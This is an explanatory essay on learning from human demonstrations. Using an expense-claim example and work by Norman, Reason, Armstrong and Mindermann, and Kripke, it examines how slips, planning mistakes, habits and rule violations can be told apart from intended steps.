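# Telling demonstrator mistakes apart from intended behavior

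## What does it mean for a demonstration to contain a mistake?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way of teaching a machine a task from recordings of someone doing it. Each recording is a demonstration, and the person performing the task is the demonstrator. The method suits tasks that would take too long to program by hand. A robot arm can learn a motion from a person guiding it through the air, and a software agent can learn an office routine from a log of clicks and keystrokes.

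The people in the recordings make errors. In the robotics paper *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) attribute these to hard tasks, distracted or hurried teachers, and machines that are awkward to steer. A learner that copies everything copies the errors too, but one that tries to remove them may also remove something the person wanted. The recording doesn't mark which steps were mistakes, so a person or an algorithm has to decide.

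An office worker records herself filing an expense claim so that a software agent can file later ones. She opens the wrong spreadsheet, notices, closes it and opens the right one. She types 1,520, although her receipt is for 1,250. She saves the form to last year's folder out of habit. She leaves out a tax field because she doesn't know that claims need one. She reaches the "submit" command through four nested menus, although a toolbar button does the same thing. The recording looks competent to anyone who doesn't have the receipt.

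### A mistake needs an intention

The keystrokes 1-5-2-0 are a mistake here because she meant to type something else. The same keystrokes would be correct if the receipt were for 1,520.

The philosopher Anscombe (1957) makes this precise with an example in *Intention*. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the purchases differ from the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. If the shopper has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, changing the word on the list would not correct his mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains the difference by the list's role. A record is supposed to match events, while an order or an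 intention sets out what the events should be.

A screen recording, like a detective's notes on what a shopper buys, records what someone did. If the demonstrator typed 1,520 when she meant to type 1,250, a recording that shows 1,520 is accurate. The mistake becomes a problem when a software agent uses the recording as instructions, because the agent never sees the number she intended. An engineer who scores the agent by its agreement with the recording will then mark 1,520 as correct and 1,250 as a deviation.

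In Anscombe's example, a mismatch between the list and the purchases is a fault in the shopper's performance "if this and this alone constitutes a mistake". That condition matters because people also depart from their lists on purpose. A shopper who finds that the butter has gone off and takes margarine instead has made no error. So even an observer who had the original list could not identify the mistakes from the mismatches alone.

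The same click can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates this with Oedipus, who can strike a man intentionally and strike his father unintentionally with the same blow. Anscombe's test is to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" The answer "I did not know I was doing that" shows that the action was not intentional under that description. The office worker can say why she is saving the form, but if asked why she is putting it among last year's papers, she will say she did not know she was. The log records the click in a single line that fits both descriptions.

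### Three standards a step can fail

A step in a demonstration can fall short of what the demonstrator meant to do, of what she would want if she knew the facts, or of the best possible performance. Writers on robot learning often don't distinguish these. Sagheb and Losey, for instance, count both wrong button presses and roundabout paths as imperfections of a human teacher.

Measured against what she meant, the wrong spreadsheet, the wrong amount and the wrong folder all fail. She would correct each of them on sight, without learning anything new about expense claims. Sagheb and Losey write this standard as an equation:

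$$a = a^* + \varepsilon$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the teacher meant to show, $a$ is the action she showed, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, which comes from an unknown distribution that can vary by situation. For the amount, $a^*$ is 1,250, $a$ is 1,520 and $\varepsilon$ is 270.

The blank tax field fits the equation less well. She had no intention about the field and carried out her plan for the form exactly, so the error relative to her plan is zero, but the claim is still defective. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) separates the two situations by asking whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan achieved its goal. The swapped digits are a failure of execution, which he calls a slip, or a lapse if the person forgets a step. The blank tax field is a failure of planning. Reason's working definition of error, as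 the Flight Safety Foundation quotes it, excludes failures caused by "the intervention of some chance agency", so she has made no mistake if the network drops and half the form disappears from the recording.

Explaining what is wrong with the blank field requires the standard of what the office worker would want if she were informed. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. If he does drink it, his action is still rational relative to his false belief. A person can also have a reason that she does not know about, because she is ignorant of some fact that would move her if she learned it. The office worker has a reason of this kind to fill in the tax field, because she wants a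 valid claim and the claim is not valid without it.

Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely on the action. Otherwise it is more accurate to say only that the person would have a reason if she knew. That seems a useful limit on a learner that tries to serve her informed wishes. A field on the form in front of her is easily close enough, but a tax provision that would have led her to book a different trip is not.

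The same distinction appears in the literature on AI alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) contrasts an agent that follows revealed preferences, meaning whatever a person's behavior shows her to prefer, with one that follows informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and informed. By the revealed-preference standard, the office worker prefers an overstated claim with no tax on it. The informed standard avoids that conclusion, but what "informed" requires is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several rival answers, including full information, freedom from relevant false beliefs, and faultless deliberation from the motives the person already has. These presumably all agree about the tax field. The menu path is less clear. If she were told about the toolbar button, she might switch to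 it, or she might keep using the menus, since she files one claim a month and knows them by heart.

The menu path fails the standard of best possible performance because it takes more clicks to reach the same result. *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026), a paper on teaching robots from flawed examples, uses this kind of standard when it defines the quality of a demonstration as the degree to which the behavior satisfies the task specifications. It also points out that a demonstration of high overall quality can still contain poor stretches. The standard appeals to engineers because they can apply it without knowing what the demonstrator was thinking. For example, a program can detect that a vehicle has left the track and subtract points.

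Someone has to write the specification, though. The menu path is a flaw if the specification counts clicks, but perfect if it requires only a correct claim. In *State of science*, a review of about sixty years of research on human error, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) observe that calling anything an error requires a judgment about what the correct path was. They also describe a tradition, dating back to the 1950s, that judges whether an action was rational given the person's knowledge, goals and constraints. By that standard, the long path is a sensible choice for someone who has only ever noticed the menus.

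The word "mistake" is better reserved for steps that the demonstrator did not intend, or would disown once she knew the facts. If it covered everything short of the best possible performance, almost every human recording would be full of mistakes, and the word would not help anyone decide which steps to copy.

### Three treatments of a step

How a learner handles a flawed step depends partly on what it learns from the recording, such as a policy or a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as picking a particular folder when the save dialog opens. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each situation or action, such as plus ten for a valid claim and minus one for every click. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the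 demonstrator's behavior, and the agent then looks for actions that score well on it.

In behavior cloning the pull toward copying is easy to see in the training rule. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives the recorded action. The penalty for that step is about 0.1 if the policy puts 90% on typing 1,520, and about 2.3 if it puts 90% on the correct 1,250 and 10% on 1,520. Sagheb and Losey note that deriving this rule requires a dataset of the actions the teacher meant to show. No such dataset exists, and the naive solution is to use the actual recordings instead.

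Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behavior, but it can still treat a mistake as intended. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies one standard version of it under revealed preferences, and describes only methods that try to remove people's cognitive biases as attempting to recover informed preferences. If the demonstrator saves the form to last year's folder, a learner using the standard version can take this as a sign that she values having it there.

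With either method, the learner can treat a given step as part of the task, discount it as noise, or read it as evidence of what the demonstrator could not do or did not know. Each choice leads to a different result for the expense claim.

| Step | Part of the task | Noise | Evidence about her limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong spreadsheet and closes it | The agent opens and closes a useless file with every claim | The agent goes straight to the right file | She confuses the two files, so her first choice of file is weak evidence of which one she wants |
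| Types 1,520 for 1,250 | The agent enters amounts that do not match the receipts | The agent enters the amount on the receipt | She sometimes swaps digits, so her typed figures need a check |
| Saves to last year's folder | New claims pile up in the wrong place | The agent needs some other source for the right folder | An old routine guides her hand, so the folder is no sign of a preference |
| Leaves out the tax field | The field stays blank in every claim | There is no action to discount, and the field stays blank | She does not know about the field, so the blank is no sign that she wants it blank |
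| Takes the long menu path | The claim arrives, slowly | The agent looks for a shorter route | She may not know about the button |

No single column gives the right answer for every row. Discounting the step is enough for the amount, provided that the agent has the receipt, and copying the menu path only adds a few seconds. The folder is harder. In one recording it looks like the same sort of accident as the digits, but it comes from habit, so five recordings from the same January might all end in the same wrong folder. Discounting doesn't help with the tax field, because the agent has to add a step that the recording lacks. Only the last column gives the agent a reason to look beyond the recording, to the form's instructions or to a colleague in accounts.

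### Two ways to fail

Copying a mistake is the obvious failure, but deleting an odd step that was intended is also a failure, and an easy one to make with this recording.

Now suppose she intended every action. She opened the other spreadsheet to check whether a colleague had already claimed the hotel bill, saw that he had not, and closed it. She saved the form in last year's folder because the trip took place in December. She took the long menu path because it leads through a preview screen, where she could check the total before submitting. The recording could be identical, but a learner that removed the apparent mistakes would drop the check against double payment, misfile the form and skip the final review. A mathematical proof shows that behavior alone cannot settle which story is true without assumptions about how people err.

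Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Sagheb and Losey's own method makes this trade-off explicit. It lets the learner suppose that the teacher meant a slightly different action from the one she showed, anywhere within a radius $\Delta$ of it. The learner then looks for a simple, consistent policy that fits the adjusted recordings. A small radius keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions, including their flaws, while a larger one produces simpler policies that may differ more from what the teacher did. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small radius for experts and a large one for beginners.

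In their experiments, which included an air hockey task and 20 human demonstrators, the method generally learned better policies than the alternatives tested. In one example, the robot learned to hit the puck every time from people who sometimes missed it. But air hockey is a favorable case, because a miss is a small deviation from a hit and nobody misses on purpose. The check for double payment is a whole extra step that might appear in one recording out of ten, and a preference for simple explanations would count against treating it as intended.

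The two failures also differ in how soon anyone notices them. An auditor can find the discrepancy when an agent enters 1,520 for a receipt of 1,250, but if the agent has dropped the check for double payment, its claims look correct until two people submit the same hotel bill.

Deleting a step can do harm even when the step was a mistake. In the original story she opened the wrong spreadsheet by accident, but closing it was a recovery step, an action that repairs an earlier mistake. If an engineer cuts both steps from the recording, the agent has no example of what to do when the wrong file opens.

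## What kinds of error do people make, and what does each look like in a recording?

The office worker noticed she had opened the wrong spreadsheet, so she closed it. She didn't notice the swapped digits, the old folder or the blank tax field, so the recording doesn't show her correcting them. Psychologists classify errors by cause, which can explain part of this difference and suggest which errors will recur in her next recording.

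### How a slip happens

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and explained them with a model of skilled action. In the model, a person stores each practiced routine as a schema, an organized piece of memory that can guide movement. An intention activates a top-level schema, which activates smaller ones for the parts of the job. Each smaller schema is triggered when the situation matches its conditions well enough. Someone who intends to drive home therefore doesn't have to think about every turn. Slips come from faults in forming the intention, activating the schemas or triggering them.

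A person can form an intention that is too vague to pick out the right object. One of Norman's informants put the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening. Norman calls this a description error, and the wrong spreadsheet is probably one too, if the two files have similar names. A person can also misread the situation and do something that would be right in a different one, such as typing text into an editor that is waiting for a command.

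Faulty activation often lets a stronger habit take over. Norman's example is a trip to the fish store, along a route almost identical to his way home. If the schema for the turn-off isn't active enough when he reaches the junction, he ends up at home without fish. Saving the form to last year's folder is the same kind of capture error. Activation can also fade, and then people leave the water out of the coffee maker or stand at an open refrigerator wondering what they came for. In the expense claim example, a similar lapse would be the office worker forgetting to attach her receipt, though she normally attaches it.

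In the last group, the right schema runs at the wrong time. A runner who was counting his steps decided to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead of him, but she greeted him first and he answered "Thirty-three." The swapped digits seem to belong here, along with spoonerisms, in which a speaker swaps parts of words. Norman warns that most slips have several causes, and many of his examples would fit more than one group.

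It is hard to say how common each kind is. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, puts intrusions of strong habits at about 40% of absent-minded slips. He also expects omissions to be the most frequent error, since a step can drop out during planning, storage in memory, execution or checking. Norman refused to give percentages for his own incidents because observers are selective about what they write down. The 40% is therefore best treated as rough evidence that habit intrusions are common.

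### Errors in the plan

Norman deliberately left out bad decisions, but the framework in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) can include them. It divides people's performance in running complex technical systems into three levels.

At the skill-based level, people act smoothly without conscious attention and can't describe how they control their actions. At the rule-based level, they respond to a familiar situation with a stored rule they learned from experience, a colleague or written instructions, and they can generally report the rule. At the knowledge-based level, no known rule fits, so people have to state the goal and work out a plan, either mentally or by trial and error. The move up to this level can be difficult. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, nobody had written a procedure for what was happening, but an operator quoted by Rasmussen told Congress that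 the crew was still trying to determine which procedure to use.

Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and planning mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. In his medical examples, a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis has made a rule-based mistake by misapplying a rule that is normally good. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose has made a knowledge-based mistake.

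The blank tax field could be either. The office worker may fill in only the starred fields because that has worked on every other form she has used, or she may never have learned that claims involve tax. A learner can't tell from the blank field which explanation is right, and it may not need to know in order to copy her.

The levels matter more for interpreting reversals. Someone working at the knowledge-based level may open a menu to test it, back out and try another, so a beginner's recording can be full of reversals without containing a single slip. A program that treats reversals as a sign of slips would flag them all.

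### How often people notice

*The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes someone who meant to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that this was not the plan. People notice other slips much later. One of Norman's informants poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and realized her mistake only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice.

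*Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, groups the ways people discover their own errors. They may notice the action itself or its outcome, or run into something that limits what they can do next, such as a form that won't submit. A diary can show how people notice errors, but it is a poor source for how often they do, because unnoticed errors don't get written down.

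The reference page *Human Error Types* reports that people detect 75% to 95% of their own skill-based errors, with an average of 86%. These figures are secondhand and should be treated as approximate.

People are worse at detecting their own errors on problems that require reasoning. In Allwood and Montgomery's *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982), ten people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems and made 56 errors. They detected 25 of them (45%), and about half of those were computational. Instructions to check each substep eliminated nine errors. The solvers most often caught an error by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value, which suggests that other errors survived because the wrong method can still give a plausible number.

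The 86% and 45% rates come from different tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. But the 45% includes computational errors, many of which were presumably slips, so the rate for planning mistakes alone may well have been lower. Reason likewise describes the detection of slips as "usually fairly rapid and effective" and the detection of mistakes as difficult, often requiring someone else to step in, in a table from his 1990 book that is reproduced in the web notes *Human Error* (2005).

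People can notice an error themselves when they can see that the result differs from what they intended. The office worker who opens the wrong file can see that it isn't the one she wanted, but when she skips the tax field, she is doing what she intended, so nothing seems wrong until she learns otherwise from an outside source. In an example from UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), a driver takes the freeway to a concert, expecting traffic to be fine, and discovers the mistake on meeting the jam. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's memoir, quotes Reason as saying that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after they are detected.

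This changes the mix of errors left in a finished recording. *Human Error Types* also reports that 61% of errors are skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. Out of 100 errors, then, 61 would be slips or lapses, and about 9 of those would go unnoticed at a detection rate of 86%. The other 38 or so would be planning mistakes, and about 21 of those would go unnoticed at a detection rate of 45%. These figures were never meant to be combined, but they illustrate how slips and lapses can be the most common errors people make and still be a minority of the ones they leave uncorrected.

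When a demonstrator notices a slip, the recording tends to contain both the error and its repair. A planning mistake is usually carried out at the same steady pace as the rest of the task, so a learner that treats hesitation as a sign of error and fluency as a sign of competence will treat the mistaken steps as correct.

People don't always notice their own slips, so fluency doesn't prove a planning mistake either. Norman describes a driver who meant to ask a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. The driver was monitoring pronunciation rather than word choice, and kept repeating the request while the passenger tried to work out what to do with the window. Sometimes the feedback arrives after the recording has stopped. The office worker may well spot her swapped digits when the wrong amount reaches her bank account two weeks later.

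### The classes side by side

People sometimes depart from the expected path by knowingly breaking a rule, which is neither a slip nor a planning mistake. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure a violation, and uses "error" only for unintended actions and decisions. For example, the office worker might tick a box on the expense form marked "I have checked the receipts" without opening them.

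| Class | Cause | In the expense claim | Likely trace | Does repetition remove it? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Vague intention or badly timed action | Opens the wrong spreadsheet; types 1,520 for 1,250 | A reversal if she notices, otherwise a stray value | Usually, if her slips vary | Discount the slip, but keep any repair as an example |
| Slip into a habit | A stronger routine takes over | Saves to last year's folder | The same wrong step, done fluently, soon after something in the routine has changed | Not while the habit lasts | Read it as evidence about her limits, and find the right folder some other way |
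| Lapse | Fading memory or an interruption | Forgets to attach the receipt | A gap where her other recordings have a step | Usually, if she remembers more often than she forgets | Discount the gap, and take the step from the other recordings |
| Planning mistake | A wrong rule or missing knowledge | Leaves the tax field blank | The same gap or wrong step every time, with no repair | No | Read it as evidence about what she didn't know, and check the form's instructions |
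| Violation | A decision to break a rule | Ticks the box without opening the receipts | A fluent departure from the written procedure, often repeated | No | Find out what the rule is for before copying or correcting the step |

The first row is qualified with "usually" because it depends on slips being scattered. Scattered errors tend to cancel out when a learner combines many recordings, but some situations keep producing the same error in different people. Reason calls these error traps. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested that badly placed signals were more to blame than careless drivers. In an office, two spreadsheets with nearly the same name could cause the same problem. Every demonstrator might open the wrong one, and adding more demonstrators would then make the mistake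 look more like standard practice.

### Shortcuts, habits and workarounds

When the office worker ticks the box without reading the receipts, she commits what Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, calls a routine violation. He compares such corner-cutting to the tracks people wear across a park's grass when the official paths are too roundabout. She has made no mistake by her own standard, since she meant to tick the box and got what she wanted. Her employer would call it a mistake, and an agent that learns from her will certify receipts that nobody has read.

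Her beliefs about the risk also matter. If she wrongly thinks that accounts will check the receipts anyway, she might disown the shortcut as soon as someone corrects her. Reason describes violations that rest on a mistaken judgment of the consequences. The same tick can therefore be both a violation and a planning mistake, so the table's rows aren't mutually exclusive.

The long menu path has no row in the table because it is a habit that she might defend if questioned. Asking her is the obvious test, but Rasmussen's levels are a reason to treat her answer with some caution. People can usually report the rules they follow but not how they control a practiced skill, so if she clicks through the path automatically, she may come up with an explanation only when asked.

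Workarounds are even harder to tell apart from mistakes. Suppose an expense form loses its attachments unless the demonstrator saves it, closes it and reopens it. In the recording, this looks like opening the wrong spreadsheet by mistake, because both show something opening, closing and opening again. If a learner removes the apparent mistake, the agent will submit claims without receipts.

Reason's closest example is from British Rail, whose rule book prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them into contact. But some coupling shackles were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. Shunters had to break the rule to couple these wagons, and some were crushed doing so. Reason calls these situational violations, and adds that people often find the forbidden method easier and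 keep using it out of habit. The office worker may likewise keep closing and reopening the form long after someone has fixed the software. Whether an agent should copy her depends on the current state of the software, which an old recording can't show.

Comparing the recording with the official procedure settles such cases only if the procedure is good and people use it. In a survey at a large petrochemical plant in England, 56% of operators and 51% of managers said they used informal instructions that workers had written for themselves. One reason workers gave for ignoring the formal instructions was that the job wouldn't get done if they followed them to the letter. Following a rule can even be the worse choice. During the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, most of the people who followed the emergency procedure and gathered at the assigned place died, while divers who disobeyed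 it and climbed down were among the survivors.

All of these classes depend on what the person intended or knew. The blank tax field could be a lapse if she knows about the field and forgot it, a planning mistake if she has never heard of it, or a violation if she knows the rule and leaves the field for accounts to fill in. A screen recording would show the same blank field in all three cases. Norman could classify his incidents because he tried to find out what each person had been thinking and how the slip came to light.

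## Can behavior alone show which steps were mistakes?

Unlike Norman, a learner with only recordings can't ask people what they meant. It may have far more material than any diary study, but no number of recordings is enough by itself to separate mistakes from intended steps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires further assumptions, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

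### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

Their model of a person has two parts. A reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, represents what she wants. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how she gets from wanting to doing. Her skill, habits, biases and forgetfulness all belong to the planner. Her policy $\pi$ is what comes out:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to know $R$, but any pair $(p, R)$ that produces $\pi$ could explain the office worker's behavior. Suppose she saves her form to last year's folder. She meant to do it if $R$ favors that folder and $p$ is competent, but she made a mistake if $R$ favors this year's folder and $p$ includes a strong habit, and both pairs produce the same click.

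Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof is trivial, as they say. For any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$. This planner describes someone who would do the same things no matter what she wanted. The recordings can't rule this out for the office worker, because they only show what she did given what she actually wanted.

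Earlier research on inverse reinforcement learning had already found milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. An expert's behavior in one setting may also fit several goals, but an observer can narrow these down by watching the expert in settings that work differently. This depends on the expert acting optimally. Otherwise, behavior in a new setting is just more of $\pi$, and the proof still applies.

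### Three readings of one wrong folder

The expense claim can be reduced to a single choice. In the save dialog, the office worker can pick last year's folder or this year's, and she picks last year's. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that can be built for any policy, and call them degenerate. The table compares them with the explanation that she acted out of habit.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for last year's folder | Reward for this year's folder | Best folder under that reward |
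|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Picks last year's folder whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Last year's |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | This year's |
| Habit | Picks the folder she has used most often | 0 | 1 | This year's |

Under the greedy reading, she never makes mistakes because whatever she did was what she wanted, while under the anti-greedy reading every action is a mistake. The anti-greedy reading gives the right folder here only because the example has one step and she got it wrong. Applied to the rest of the form, it would imply that she didn't want to enter her own name correctly.

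### What a wrong guess can cost

An agent that has to act for her might try to limit the damage from its ignorance. The usual measure of damage is regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent's own policy earns. If $\rho$ is the agent's policy, $V_R^{\rho}$ the total reward it can expect under $R$, and $V_R^{*}$ the best possible total, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\rho}$$

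and for every policy $\rho$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\rho',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\rho', R)$$

Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The agent can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the demonstrator's behavior.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive a faulty reward signal. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose the right folder is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the agent picks this year's folder with probability $q$. Its regret is $1 - q$ if she wants this year's folder and $q$ if she wants last year's. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, which is at least half the worst possible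 regret. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by flipping a coin.

This is a bound on the worst case, so it doesn't predict how an agent would do with ordinary people. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but their theorem guarantees only half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues didn't find their own result surprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection to the truth. They concluded that researchers should state precisely how the signal relates to the truth.

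### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The degenerate readings look contrived, but measured by Kolmogorov complexity they are about as simple as an explanation can be, so a preference for simplicity would not rule them out. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity because preferring simpler explanations does make learning possible despite many theorems of this kind.

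The reason is that every explanation contains the policy. Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward can run one on the other and get her behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. In the other direction, someone who has a program for her behavior needs only a few more lines to build a degenerate reading. For the indifferent one, the extra lines amount to "ignore the reward and run this program". For the greedy one, they amount to "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else". So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits her behavior,

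$$K(p_{\pi}, 0) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c$$

where $p_{\pi}$ is the indifferent planner, 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere, and $c$ is a small constant. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy readings.

A reasonable explanation of a person's behavior seems to need more detail, because it has to reproduce everything she does and also sort it into wants and errors. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. A full explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations need this extra detail, and support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational,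 both between and within cultures. Some people also change their minds about it after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the case, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Perhaps the shortest program for the office worker's behavior already represents a valid claim in one part and her habits in another, because that is how her mind works. The reasonable reading might then be nearly as short as the degenerate ones, but it wouldn't be shorter, since they can use the same program unchanged.

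Simplicity also can't separate a reasonable reading from its mirror image. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the new explanation is longer by roughly two minus signs. Under it, the office worker wants an invalid claim and is so bad at getting one that her claims are mostly valid.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Counting computing time doesn't rule out the indifferent reading, which runs about as fast as the policy. Counting only the reward's complexity favors a reward of zero, and counting only the planner's favors the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate readings, but a reading that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could still meet that requirement.

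### How much the argument assumes

Assuming that the observer knows the whole policy is generous, since a real learner has only a few recordings. But the observer still sees only behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate what that leaves out. Alice has a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob has been betting as if he holds that hand. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Someone who could inspect her reasoning, and knew what each part of it stood for, would see whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob. Most people would instead watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but that works only if she is trying to get what she wants, which is already an assumption about her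 planner.

The simplicity argument also depends on the programming language, because a program's length does. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of the office worker's behavior is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number take little code. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so a critic can reject this premise. But the critic would then have to choose a language that has short expressions for human wants and failings, and that choice would be an assumption about people.

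The term "reasonable" is even less precise. Armstrong and Mindermann call a reading reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they note that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem. Those judgments vary, so there may be no single reasonable reading of the office worker's behavior. People could easily disagree about whether her long menu path was a mistake, but they would hardly disagree about the swapped digits. A learner that got only clear cases like this right would still be useful.

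### Kripke's adder

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

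If so, the answer that fits her past meaning is 5. Every sum she has ever done is consistent with both functions.

She might reply that she would have said 125 if asked earlier. This appeals to her dispositions, meaning what she would do in situations that may never arise, and a complete list of them would be much like Armstrong and Mindermann's fully known policy. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. This person may be adding incorrectly or correctly following another rule. If this person's dispositions define the rule, the answers follow it perfectly, as on the greedy reading. We can call them errors only if we already know that the person meant to add.

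Kripke also considers simplicity and rejects it. His doubt goes deeper than Armstrong and Mindermann's because it is about whether any fact settles what a person meant, not just whether an observer could find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that his skeptic allows a person perfect access to every fact about her own mind and behavior, and still denies that any of them makes it true that she meant addition. Someone can reject that conclusion and accept the result about planners, because the office worker may know which folder she meant even if the learner can't tell from her clicks.

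In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman replies that no single disposition has to settle what a person means. Someone might call a distant raccoon a "cat" in poor light. This counts as a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of what they would say. They would call the animal a raccoon from closer up, and they would agree that cats don't turn into raccoons when people approach them.

The reply works well for slips. If the office worker moves the form to the right folder whenever she notices it in the wrong one, her correction conflicts with the original save, and the save looks like the error. The reply works less well for the person who always answers 10 to 6 + 5, unless something else she does, such as counting objects, conflicts with her answer. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends the appeal to dispositions differently, arguing that for many ordinary words a systematic mistake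 of this kind isn't coherently possible. Systematic mistakes do seem possible in filing expense claims, since people can leave out a required field for years.

Jackman's reply doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann either, because his view relies on a principle of charity, meaning some rule for choosing the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of a person. The greedy reading would reward the office worker for saving the form in one folder and then moving it to another. To treat the move as a correction, the learner has to assume that people's second thoughts are usually better evidence of what they want than their first actions.

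### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In their view, the standard one in machine learning, noisy rationality, is too strong because it leaves out systematic bias, while simplicity alone is too weak. They hope that a few modest assumptions between these extremes would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

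Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, made an early attempt to learn a demonstrator's biases from behavior. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Because the same behavior could still come from a demonstrator who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them, one version also assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and another that the learner knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks.

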